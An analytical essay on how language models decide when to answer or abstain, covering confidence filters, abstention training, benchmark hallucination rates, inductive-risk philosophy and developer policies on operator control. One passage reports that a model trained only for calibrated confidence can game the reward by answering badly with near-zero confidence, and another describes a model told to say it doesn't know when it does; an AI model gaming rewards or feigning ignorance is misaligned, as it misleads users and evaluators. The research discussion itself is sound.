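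The more elaborate I-CALM prompt includes a request for a confidence score and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. It also sets payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With this prompt, Gemini answered 71% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 56% and Llama 45%. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong fell from 53% with a plain prompt to 36%. Under the prompt's payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least 70%, so no more than 30% of answers should be wrong, but all three models exceeded 30%.

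Results with more extreme payoffs suggest that the models weren't doing the calculation. The experimenters demanded a best guess after every abstention, so they knew which questions the model would have got wrong. With the original payoffs, GPT-5 mini abstained on 48.1% of those questions in one test. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should have moved the threshold to 0.994, but the abstention rate barely changed, at 47.4%. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 to 40, the rate rose to 77.6%. At that reward the model should never have answered, since a correct answer earned only 1 point, yet it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. The larger reward seems to have worked as a strong hint to abstain more.

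### Why the instruction studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found almost no response to an instruction, while Kumaran and colleagues found a clear response. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. One is that a model can use a stated threshold directly but has to convert a stated penalty into a threshold. For example, a model told that it loses 9 points for each error has to work out that it should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

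The prompts also differ in how they present abstention. In Wang and colleagues' test, abstaining earned nothing. The I-CALM prompt rewarded it, and Kumaran and colleagues' test offered it as a numbered option that led to expert advice. In the two studies that varied the penalty, its size made little difference. Both tested GPT-5 mini, which became more cautious only when abstaining itself became more attractive.

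The tasks also differed. Picking option 5 from a short list is easier than breaking off an attempt at a very hard exam question. Zong and colleagues did isolate the effect of rewarding abstention, by changing the reward while keeping the model and questions the same. But none of these studies compared a stated threshold with a stated penalty under the same controls, so it is uncertain how much that difference contributes. In Kalai and colleagues' test, described earlier, the four frontier models answered too often even when the prompt stated the credit for abstaining, which is a reason not to rely on rewards alone.

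The models in these studies date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may follow instructions about confidence more closely. An operator can test this by running the same few hundred questions at several stated thresholds. If coverage doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises, or if the error rate at a threshold of 0.9 is well above 10%, the instruction isn't working as a threshold.

Instructions are much worse at setting how often a model abstains than at getting it to abstain on the right questions, which even a loosely followed instruction may do. Zong and colleagues compared the I-CALM prompt with a filter based on stated confidence, at equal coverage. The prompt produced fewer errors for Llama (51.5% against 57.1%) and slightly fewer for Gemini, but the filter produced fewer for GPT-5 mini (32.3% against 35.5%).

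### Filtering answers after the model has written them

Post-hoc selection uses separate software to decide whether to give the model's answer, based on whether a confidence score meets a threshold. Whoever runs the software can change the threshold at any time without changing the model, and the model can't override it. The quality of the result depends on the confidence score, which can come from several sources.

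- **Word probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it writes. The simplest score is the average of their logarithms over the answer. It costs almost nothing, but it confuses doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing.
- **Self-evaluation.** The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and compares the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False".
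- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers the same question several more times, and the software groups the answers by meaning. Zhang and colleagues drew ten extra answers and computed their semantic entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten give the same date for the end of Windows XP support, the entropy is 0. If seven give one date and three another, it is 0.61, and the confidence is lower.
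- **A probe.** A small statistical classifier reads the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it produces its next word. Someone first has to train the classifier on answers already marked right or wrong. After that it adds very little cost.
- **Stated confidence.** The software asks the model for a number and uses it as the score.

To compare filters with abstention training fairly, Zhang and colleagues matched the two methods' coverage. They measured the share of questions an abstention-trained model answered, set the filter's threshold to let through the same share, and compared the error rates.

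Before TruthRL training, Qwen2.5-7B would have got about 669 of every 1,000 questions wrong on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The TruthRL version answered 506 and withheld 494, including about 432 that the original model got wrong. A filter on the original model, using repeated sampling, also withheld 494 answers, of which slightly more, about 435, were wrong. Of the 506 questions each system answered, TruthRL got about 205 wrong and the filtered model about 234, because training had also corrected about 33 more answers than it had spoiled.

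The same pattern held on average across the nine combinations of model and question set. Of the questions TruthRL declined to answer, the original model got 84.3% wrong. For filters, the share was 84.6% with repeated sampling, 74.8% with self-evaluation and 59.5% with word probabilities. Abstention training was therefore no better than the repeated-sampling filter at choosing which answers to withhold, and its advantage came from improving the answers.

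That suggested training a model only to answer correctly, then filtering its answers. In the Natural Questions example, this approach, with a probe as the filter, had an error rate of 38.6%, compared with 40.5% for TruthRL. Across all nine combinations and three TruthRL rewards, it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. It beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points.

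The filter's average lead over TruthRL is less solid than it looks, because all of it came from one model. On Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, the filter's error rate was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models it was 0.30 points higher. With repeated sampling in place of the probe, the overall lead shrank to 0.17 points. The filter seems to roughly match TruthRL in accuracy, and it also has an adjustable threshold.

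All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and every question had a short factual answer. A filter is harder to apply to a long report in which one claim out of thirty is false. Accuracy training also often weakened the signals that came from the model itself, particularly for Llama, while the probe kept working because the experimenters refitted it to the new version. An operator would therefore have to check the filter again each time the supplier updated the model.

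Moving the threshold also doesn't guarantee a low error rate. At TruthRL's coverage, about 26% of the answers that passed the filter were wrong on average. The operator can try to reduce errors by withholding more answers, but semantic entropy and average word probabilities aren't probabilities of being right. The operator can't know what error rate a threshold of 0.9 will give until somebody has measured how often answers with each score are correct, using questions with known answers.

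### Training the model to report its confidence

Developers can help by training the model to report its confidence accurately, which doesn't require choosing a threshold during training. Wu and colleagues tried this after their model ignored stated thresholds. The new model answers every problem and reports a confidence p, and software withholds the answer if p is below the chosen threshold. Averaging the reward over all possible thresholds gives 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², so the model does best by reporting p = q.

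Wu and colleagues trained their small model only on maths, but it was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA's factual questions as much larger models, including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It answered far fewer of the questions correctly, so a model's confidence can be a good guide to whether its answers are right even when its accuracy is low.

Che and colleagues recommend nearly the same design but warn that if training rewards only accurate confidence reports, a model can score well on hard questions by answering badly and reporting a confidence near zero. They show that the reward for a correct answer has to carry more weight than the reward for accurate confidence. In their single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this kind of training ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy on questions like those the model had stopped answering after abstention training. Their confidence score came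 from a probe, and they didn't test confidence that the model states in words.

### A filter cannot restore a missing answer

An operator may also want to combine the two methods by putting a filter on a model that already abstains. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B. The filter worked well at low coverage, sometimes better than it did on the model trained only for accuracy. But it could only add abstentions, because when the model has written "I don't know", the filter has no answer to release at any setting.

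The limit was tight in some cases. On PopQA, the trained model answered 20% of the questions, so an operator could choose any coverage up to 20%. This would suit the law firm better than the pub quiz team, which would get no answer to four out of five questions.

Abstention training therefore sets a minimum abstention rate for anyone who relies on a filter, whether or not the developer intended it. That minimum is hard to predict from the reward used in training. If the developer instead trains the model to answer everything, the operator can use the filter to set any abstention rate.

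The ways around the floor are crude. One is to instruct the model never to abstain, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. The operator could then filter the answers with their own threshold, if the model complies and a good confidence score is available.

An operator with the model's weights can go further. The silenced model in Che and colleagues' experiment gave correct answers once they forced it past the decision to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma abstained by adding a pattern associated with high or low confidence to its internal activity. This took abstention from 66.5% of questions down to 7.0% without retraining, but it didn't separate good answers from bad very well. Accuracy among the answers given fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so many of the withheld answers were about as good as the ones the model gave.

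### Who can obtain the confidence scores

A party's choice of filter depends on how much of the model it can access. An operator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use every score. Most product companies instead use an interface called an API to send questions to a model on the developer's servers, and they receive only what the developer chooses to return.

| Source of the score | Operator with the weights | Operator using an API | End user |
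|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Yes | For some models | Not in an ordinary chat |
| Repeated sampling | Yes | Yes, at the cost of extra answers | By asking again and comparing |
| Probe on hidden states | Yes, with marked answers to train it | Only if the API returns hidden states | No |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Access to word probabilities varies by model. Kumaran and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Zong and colleagues could compute a score from them for Llama, but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. An operator who builds a filter on word probabilities could therefore lose it by switching models. Repeated sampling needs no special access, but generating ten extra answers per question multiplies the cost of running a busy service. The probe, which did best overall in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, is the hardest to use through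 an API.

The developer decides what the API returns, which also affects how well operators can set their own thresholds. An operator that gets only the model's stated confidence can still build a filter, and filtering on stated confidence alone brought large gains in Wang and colleagues' test. But Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than word probabilities did.

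End users have the fewest options. The lawyer can ask for a confidence figure with each answer and disregard everything below 90%, or ask the same question in several separate conversations and check whether the answers agree. Either way, she has to filter out doubtful answers herself, after reading them.

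## Deciding what the developer should fix for every product

The developer trains the model and decides what its API returns, so it already has more control over the threshold than anyone else. It could set the same threshold for every product. The example of the lawyer and the crossword solver showed the drawbacks of a shared threshold, but people also benefit when every product behaves alike.

One gain is that people can apply what they learn from one product to the next. In that example, 95% of the answers are right at a threshold of 0.9 and 71% at 0.1. Suppose the lawyer's firm uses a product set to 0.9, and she has learned over months that its answers are nearly always right. She then asks a travel company's assistant whether she needs a visa. It runs on the same model, but the company has set it to 0.1. The answer looks like the ones she gets at work, so she trusts it as much, though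 this assistant is wrong nearly six times as often.

A single threshold also takes less work to test. Measuring a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 1,800 marked answers. A developer can mark that many for each model, but a dental practice with a chatbot probably can't. How much work a single threshold saves depends on how it is applied. If it is a filter, one set of marked answers gives the error rate at every threshold, because the tester can sort the answers by confidence and count the errors above any cut-off. The developer could then publish the whole risk-coverage curve with little more work than measuring one point on it. Instructions and abstention training change which answers the model writes, so each setting needs its own test.

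The third argument is that most people keep whatever setting they are given. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) reports that when a large American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically, participation rose from less than half to 86%, though anyone could still opt out. Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose automatically between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

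If operators and users behave the same way with a threshold, most of them will keep the developer's default even if they are allowed to change it. That is a good reason to choose the default carefully, but a poor reason to lock it. A lock affects only the few who would have changed the setting, and they probably include people like the lawyer, for whom the consequences of a wrong answer or an "I don't know" are far from typical.

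### How far apart the developers are

The argument from consistency assumes that people would meet the same threshold whichever developer's product they used. At present each developer sets its own, and the results differ widely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that shows this difference, made up of 6,000 difficult questions on law, health, software engineering and other fields. Researchers at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave the questions to 36 models without search tools. The prompt told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

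Artificial Analysis' current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. The error rate is instead the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 10, its hallucination rate is 20/30, or 67%, and its error rate is 20/90, or 22%.

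Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. Its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, is 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Argon is much less accurate than Fable 5.1. It makes so few errors that an accuracy above about 49% would have put its net score in the top three, but its score isn't there.

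Different thresholds alone could produce a spread this wide. The invented model that answered 1,000 questions would have a hallucination rate of 100% at a threshold of 0.1, 32% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.9. Real models also differ in what they know and how well they recognize their own errors, so readers can't infer a developer's threshold from the rate alone.

The choice between Carbon and Fable 5.1 shows how the difference affects users. The figures below are per 100 questions, with the numbers of right and wrong answers inferred from the published scores. As in the earlier example, the penalty is 1/9 of a point for the solver, 1 point for the student and 9 points for the lawyer.

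| Model | Right | Wrong | Solver's score | Student's score | Lawyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 58 | 54 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 66 | 46 | −130 |

The solver should use Fable 5.1 and the lawyer should use Carbon. The two models score equally when the penalty for an error is about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.35. Anyone who can choose between developers can therefore choose a threshold indirectly, but an operator who wants both Fable 5.1's knowledge and Carbon's caution can't get that combination by switching developers.

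### A low hallucination rate is not overall quality

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It doesn't measure how often the model fails, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. In one earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

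A model with a low rate can even be less reliable when it does answer. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong, and more than half its answers were errors. On the same version of the test, Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, yet only about a quarter of its answers were wrong, because it knew so much more. (Artificial Analysis had changed the model that marks the answers in the meantime, so small differences between the two mean little.)

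The net score has its own weakness, as Jackson and colleagues point out, because a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. They also found that neither a model's size nor its general ability reliably predicted its hallucination rate. This suggests that a developer can't expect its models to stop guessing as they improve, and that training strongly affects how often they guess.

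Benchmarks can influence that training and leave a model with an answering threshold that nobody chose. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the company's overall index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. These weights would give each model a different threshold if its developer trained for the index. For Carbon, one more answer raises the index only if its chance of being right is above about 58%. Fable 5.1 would gain almost nothing by turning an abstention into a right answer, because its accuracy would rise but the same wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

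### One developer's setting changes too

A fixed threshold might at least make products from the same developer consistent, but the record since late 2025 is not encouraging. The table compares successive models on the original version of the test. The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the Anthropic figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the Google figures from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

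| Developer | Earlier model | Hallucination rate | Later model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 63.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% |

GPT-6 Astra was also 4 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor, so OpenAI improved the model on both counts. Anthropic's change was closer to a trade-off. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong ones. The net score stayed level, so the student would have been no better or worse off, but the lawyer would have lost about 14 points.

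These changes don't prove that the developers moved a threshold, because a model that recognizes its errors better will give fewer wrong answers at the same threshold. Either way, a user who had learned how far to trust ChatGPT's answers under GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to learn again under Astra.

The same model can also behave differently depending on its reasoning effort. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings and writes 11 times as much at the highest as at the lowest. Its accuracy on v1.1 was 68% and 67% at the top two settings, but we can't infer from this how readily it guesses at the lowest. In the Confidence Bench study described earlier, GPT-5's confidence scores became less accurate at low effort. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI published Astra's best score at any effort for each evaluation, so the results may not all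 come from the same setting.

Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5.1 with a fallback that sends requests flagged for safety to another Claude model. That model wrote about 4% of the output across the company's whole index. A user whose harmless question triggers the safety filter may therefore unknowingly get an answer from a model with a different tendency to guess.

A fixed threshold would give people consistent behaviour only if each developer held its models to a stated error rate through every update and effort setting, and all developers agreed on that rate. Preventing operators from changing the threshold doesn't meet either condition. It makes products more alike if they are built on the same version of the same model, so it helps the lawyer with her visa question only if her firm and the travel company happen to use the same version.

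### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about a similar choice. Richard Rudner pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because people could die if the claim about the drug is false.

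The penalty rule rests on the same reasoning, except that it measures how bad a mistake is in points rather than by its moral seriousness. If Rudner is right, a developer who trains a model to answer or abstain makes a judgement about harm, even if the engineers think of the threshold as a technical setting.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and leave the decision to the people who have to act. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey can both use the probability that the batch is safe, but a single verdict on the batch can't suit them both, because the consequences of a mistake are different.

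Jeffrey's physician and vet are in the same position as the lawyer and the solver. His view favours a model that reports its confidence and leaves the threshold to somebody who knows the stakes. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, which partly combines Jeffrey's view with Rudner's. The standard depends on how serious an error would be, as Rudner wanted, but the person asking sets that standard.

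Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 70% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. This seems right about a person's beliefs, but it is less convincing for a language model, whose raw score is only a number until somebody checks how often answers with that score are right. To check this, they have to accept or reject each answer in the test.

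Jackson and colleagues' marking instructions show how much judgement this takes. An answer of "100.2 million" counts as correct if the true figure is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct if the true figure is 28 million. "1.5" is wrong if the right software version is 1.5.0. An accountant or a programmer could reasonably mark these answers differently, which would change the model's measured accuracy at each level of confidence. Sánchez's audit had the same problem on a larger scale.

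Heather Douglas made a similar argument about laboratory science in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Even someone who reported only the probability that dioxin causes cancer would have relied on the pathologists' decisions about borderline slides.

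So a developer has to make some judgements to supply a confidence score, but it can make them without knowing who is asking. It can decide once whether 28.1 is close enough to 28, publish the rule and apply it to every model. An operator who needs a stricter rule can mark the test answers again. But the developer can't decide once whether a 30% chance of error is acceptable, because it is acceptable for the solver but not for the lawyer.

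It is therefore worth having the developer fix the meaning of the confidence score for every product. If a score of 0.9 meant, in every version, that 90% of answers with that score were right on a published set of questions, marked by a published rule, operators could set different thresholds on a common scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, does something like this in words. Its reports use "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%, and governments decide which findings to act on.

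### A high standard for a mixed audience

Many people will never choose a threshold, and the developer often doesn't know who they are. Stephen John's work on scientific advice gives the best philosophical argument for setting one for them. In *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication* (2015), which uses research on neonicotinoid pesticides as its main case, John argues that scientists who address the public can't know who will rely on a finding or how an error would harm each of those people. If they adjusted the standard of evidence to their own view of the harm, readers with different values couldn't safely rely on what they said. John concludes that scientists should keep to fixed, high standards in public, because a claim that satisfies a demanding reader will satisfy the others too.

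The earlier example partly supports him. Of its three thresholds, only 0.9 left nobody worse off than if the model had said nothing. So a developer who knows nothing about the person asking, and who wants above all to avoid making anyone worse off by answering, should choose the high threshold.

But no threshold is high enough for everybody. A person who loses 99 points for each wrong answer would score −1,600 at a threshold of 0.9, since 20 of the 400 answers are wrong. To protect that person, the developer would have to set the threshold so high that the model answered nothing. The developer therefore has to choose a threshold that is high enough for most people, and decide how many of the people whom wrong answers harm unusually badly it is willing to leave exposed.

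Abstaining can also do harm. Scoring it as 0 assumes that a person who gets no answer is no worse off than before. Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is poisonous, and the model is 70% confident that it is. At a threshold of 0.9 it would say "I don't know", although a 70% chance of poison is more than enough reason to leave the mushroom alone. If it were 70% confident that the mushroom was safe, abstaining would be much better than simply calling it safe. How much harm an error does depends on which answer is wrong, and a single threshold for all answers can't account for that. Similarly, in the pesticide case, a high standard for announcing harm to bees can mean that farmers go on using the chemical.

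In *Varying Evidential Standards as a Matter of Justice*, which discusses the IPCC's reports, Ahmad Elabbar objects that a uniform high standard of evidence is unfair. Scientists have studied some parts of the world far less than others, so the standard leaves people in the neglected regions with fewer findings to plan by. Language models could create a similar inequality. They tend to be less reliable on places and subjects that their training data covers thinly, so someone who asks about the tenancy law of a small country will get "I don't know" more often than someone who asks about California's. A lower threshold for answering would give that person more answers but also more wrong ones. The real remedy is a model that is more reliable on these subjects. Until there is one, an answer marked as doubtful may be more useful than a confident guess or no answer.

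The analogy with public science is also imperfect because a journal article is the same for every reader, while a model writes a separate answer for each person. An operator also often knows a good deal about its users. John's argument is therefore strongest for a general-purpose chatbot with no information about the person asking. It supports a cautious default there, but gives little reason to stop a quiz software company from lowering the threshold for its own product. How much freedom operators get in practice depends on the developers' published rules.

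### When every product declines the same questions

A fixed threshold may have another drawback, which wouldn't appear in a test of any single product. If many products share one model and one threshold, somebody who gets "I don't know" from one will get it from all of them.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in hiring and lending, under the name "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate judgement. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose takes the next name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. If they judge independently, the second firm's ranking adds new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can make worse hires overall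 when both use the algorithm, even though it would improve either firm's choices if that firm were hiring alone.

That result doesn't carry over to answering questions, because it depends on the firms competing for the same applicants, so that one firm's choice changes who is left for the other. When a help desk tells one employee when support for Windows XP ended, it can still give everyone else the same answer.

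In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied a different harm that is easier to apply here, in which every system fails the same person. Their measure divides the observed rate of these shared failures by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably produced more of these failures. Results for systems built on a shared general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how they adapted the model to each task.

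Suppose three products each decline 25% of questions, as the invented model does at a threshold of 0.5. If they declined independently, all three would decline about 1.6% of questions. If they shared a model and a threshold, all three would decline the same 25%, and Bommasani and colleagues' measure would be 16.

How much that matters depends on where else the person can go. Someone whom every employer or lender rejects is left without a job or a loan, but someone who gets no answer from three chatbots can still use a search engine, read the manual or ask a technician, and "I don't know" is a useful prompt to do so. The loss is greatest for people without a good alternative, for example because their employer has replaced the help desk with a chatbot or because nobody nearby speaks their language. The model may also be least likely to answer these people's questions correctly.

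Letting operators choose their own thresholds would have a limited benefit, because products built on one model would still rank questions by the same confidence scores. A product with a lower threshold would answer every question that a stricter one answers, plus some with lower scores. Those extra answers would help the solver, but the lawyer would just get more guesses, since lowering the threshold doesn't add to the model's knowledge.

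A low shared threshold causes a more serious problem, because products can also give the same wrong answers. In the example, 16% of the answers given at a threshold of 0.5 are wrong. If three products erred independently at that rate, all three would be wrong only about 0.4% of the time. If they all used the same model, they would usually repeat the same mistake, and someone who checked an answer with all three would take their agreement as confirmation. If all three abstained, that person would at least know they still didn't have an answer.

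Choosing products from different developers is only a partial safeguard. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

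For now, though, developers' thresholds differ widely. A question that Gemini 4 Argon declines may well get an answer from Fable 5.1, but the answer may be wrong. These differences undermine the case for consistency, but they also make it less likely that every model will decline the same question. A rule that made all developers adopt one threshold would reduce that protection, so it would have to benefit people who move between products enough to justify the loss.

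The worry about monoculture also applies to a confidence scale that the developer fixes for everyone. If the model's confidence score is 95% on questions about pension law but only 70% of its answers are right, every operator that sets its threshold above 70% and no higher than 95% will let through the same bad answers.

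## Deciding what operators may change

An operator that sells a pensions assistant can find this kind of failure by collecting a few hundred customer questions and asking a pensions adviser to mark the model's answers. The developer is unlikely to test pension law in that much detail, because people also use its model to write code and plan holidays.

The operator also controls what happens after the model says "I don't know." That response does little harm at a help desk where a technician takes over within two minutes, but at three in the morning, with nobody on duty, an employee may lose a night's work. Only the operator can decide whether to lower the threshold for answering during the night shift or hire a night technician and keep the threshold high.

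Staffing can matter as much as the harm from errors when choosing a threshold. Suppose a service gets 1,000 questions a day, with the same spread of confidence as in the lawyer's example, and has staff to handle 250. A threshold of 0.5 sends staff 250 questions and lets through 120 wrong answers. A threshold of 0.9 lets through only 20 wrong answers but sends staff 600 questions, so 350 customers get no reply that day. Only somebody who knows the length of the queue can weigh those delays against the extra errors.

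### Whose losses the operator counts

An operator may be able to find the best threshold for answering but not want to use it. For example, a support desk saves money whenever the model answers instead of a person, but the customer bears much of the harm from a wrong answer.

Suppose a reply from a person costs the company $6 and the customer $2 in waiting time. A wrong answer from the model costs the company $8 in repeat calls and the customer $32 on average, because some customers miss the deadline for returning a faulty phone. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of an error times its cost is less than the cost of handing the question to a person. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the condition for the company alone is (1 − p) × 8 < 6, so its best threshold is 0.25. With the customer's costs included, the condition is (1 − p) × 40 < 8, and the threshold rises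 to 0.8.

In the 1,000-question example, these two thresholds differ only on the 300 questions where the model's confidence is 0.4 or 0.6, and it gets half of those right. When the model answers them, the company saves $1,800 in staff time and loses $1,200 to errors, a net gain of $600. Its customers save $600 in waiting time and lose $4,800 to errors, so they are $4,200 worse off.

OpenAI relies partly on competition to constrain operators. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it gives operators broad latitude because those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. But competition discourages abstentions more than errors, because customers notice immediately when an assistant keeps replying "I don't know", whereas they may not recognise a wrong answer until it causes trouble, and may never trace the trouble back to it. Competition is therefore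 more likely to make operators lower their thresholds than raise them. It also does little for the owner of the faulty phone, who has to use the support desk of the company that sold it.

An operator can also be too cautious. A bank that worries mainly about complaints might have its assistant decline nearly every question about mortgages, depriving customers of correct answers even to easy questions. The conflict between operators and users is smallest when the operator itself suffers from the errors, as a company does when its help desk serves its own employees.

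### What OpenAI and Anthropic let operators change

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Operators direct their own applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous one and found the order of authority essentially unchanged.

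OpenAI's fixed rules take priority over the operator's instructions, which take priority over the user's. Below the fixed rules are two kinds of defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override "user-level" defaults, such as truthfulness. Hints from the context can also override "guidelines", such as those on tone.

In the October 2025 version, the rules against lying and factual errors were user-level defaults, but the rule on expressing uncertainty was only a guideline. Under that guideline, the model was supposed to mention its doubts whenever they should affect what the user does, and to take more care when an error could do more harm. Operators could therefore remove hedges more easily than they could permit false statements. Even an instruction to write in a travel brand's cheerful voice might count as a hint to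 leave out doubts. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026.

The 2025 guideline also affects operators who want to filter answers by stated confidence. Under it, the model should by default express doubt in ordinary words such as "I think", and give percentages only if the operator or user explicitly asks for them.

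OpenAI holds its own products to a stricter standard. It committed not to let customisation in ChatGPT override anything above the guideline level, but it only encourages API operators to do the same. This commitment is part of the "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the new version.

In one example from the 2025 text, an operator tells the model to hide the fact that it runs on GPT-4 and to say it doesn't know. When a user asks, the model replies that it isn't sure. OpenAI marks this as correct behaviour but warns that misleading people may break its usage policies. An operator could therefore make the model say "I don't know" even when it has the answer. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps such changes transparent. This holds when the user gives the instruction, but users usually can't see what an operator has written.

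*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company also uses it in training. Under its rules, Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further as far as the operator allows. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (Mowshowitz) lists "calibrated" as one part of honesty, meaning that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

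Operators can tell Claude to decline whole topics and don't have to explain why, as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason. In the constitution's example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should assume the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and tell customers it can't discuss the subject. But an operator can't have Claude deceive users with false information, and Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

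These rules give operators nearly complete freedom to make Claude abstain more. An operator can probably also ask for Claude's best guess every time, but Claude should still make clear that it is guessing. Anthropic therefore requires Claude to be honest about its confidence but lets operators choose the threshold. That seems to me a sensible limit in general, because an operator may have good reasons to choose almost any threshold but rarely has a good reason to present a guess as a certainty. The support desk with a threshold of 0.25 would do much less harm if its customers knew which answers to check.

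Neither company gives operators a numerical threshold for when the model should answer, and both documents describe only how the model should behave. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec doesn't cover the whole product. An operator's own software could withhold an honest answer, or delete "I think" from it, even if the model followed the spec.

### Commercial products with an adjustable threshold

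The AWS filter mentioned earlier is the contextual grounding check in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. It scores each response on whether the operator's documents support it and on whether it addresses the question. In AWS's example, the source names the capitals of the UK and Japan, and a user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" fails on support, while "The capital of UK is London" is true but fails on relevance.

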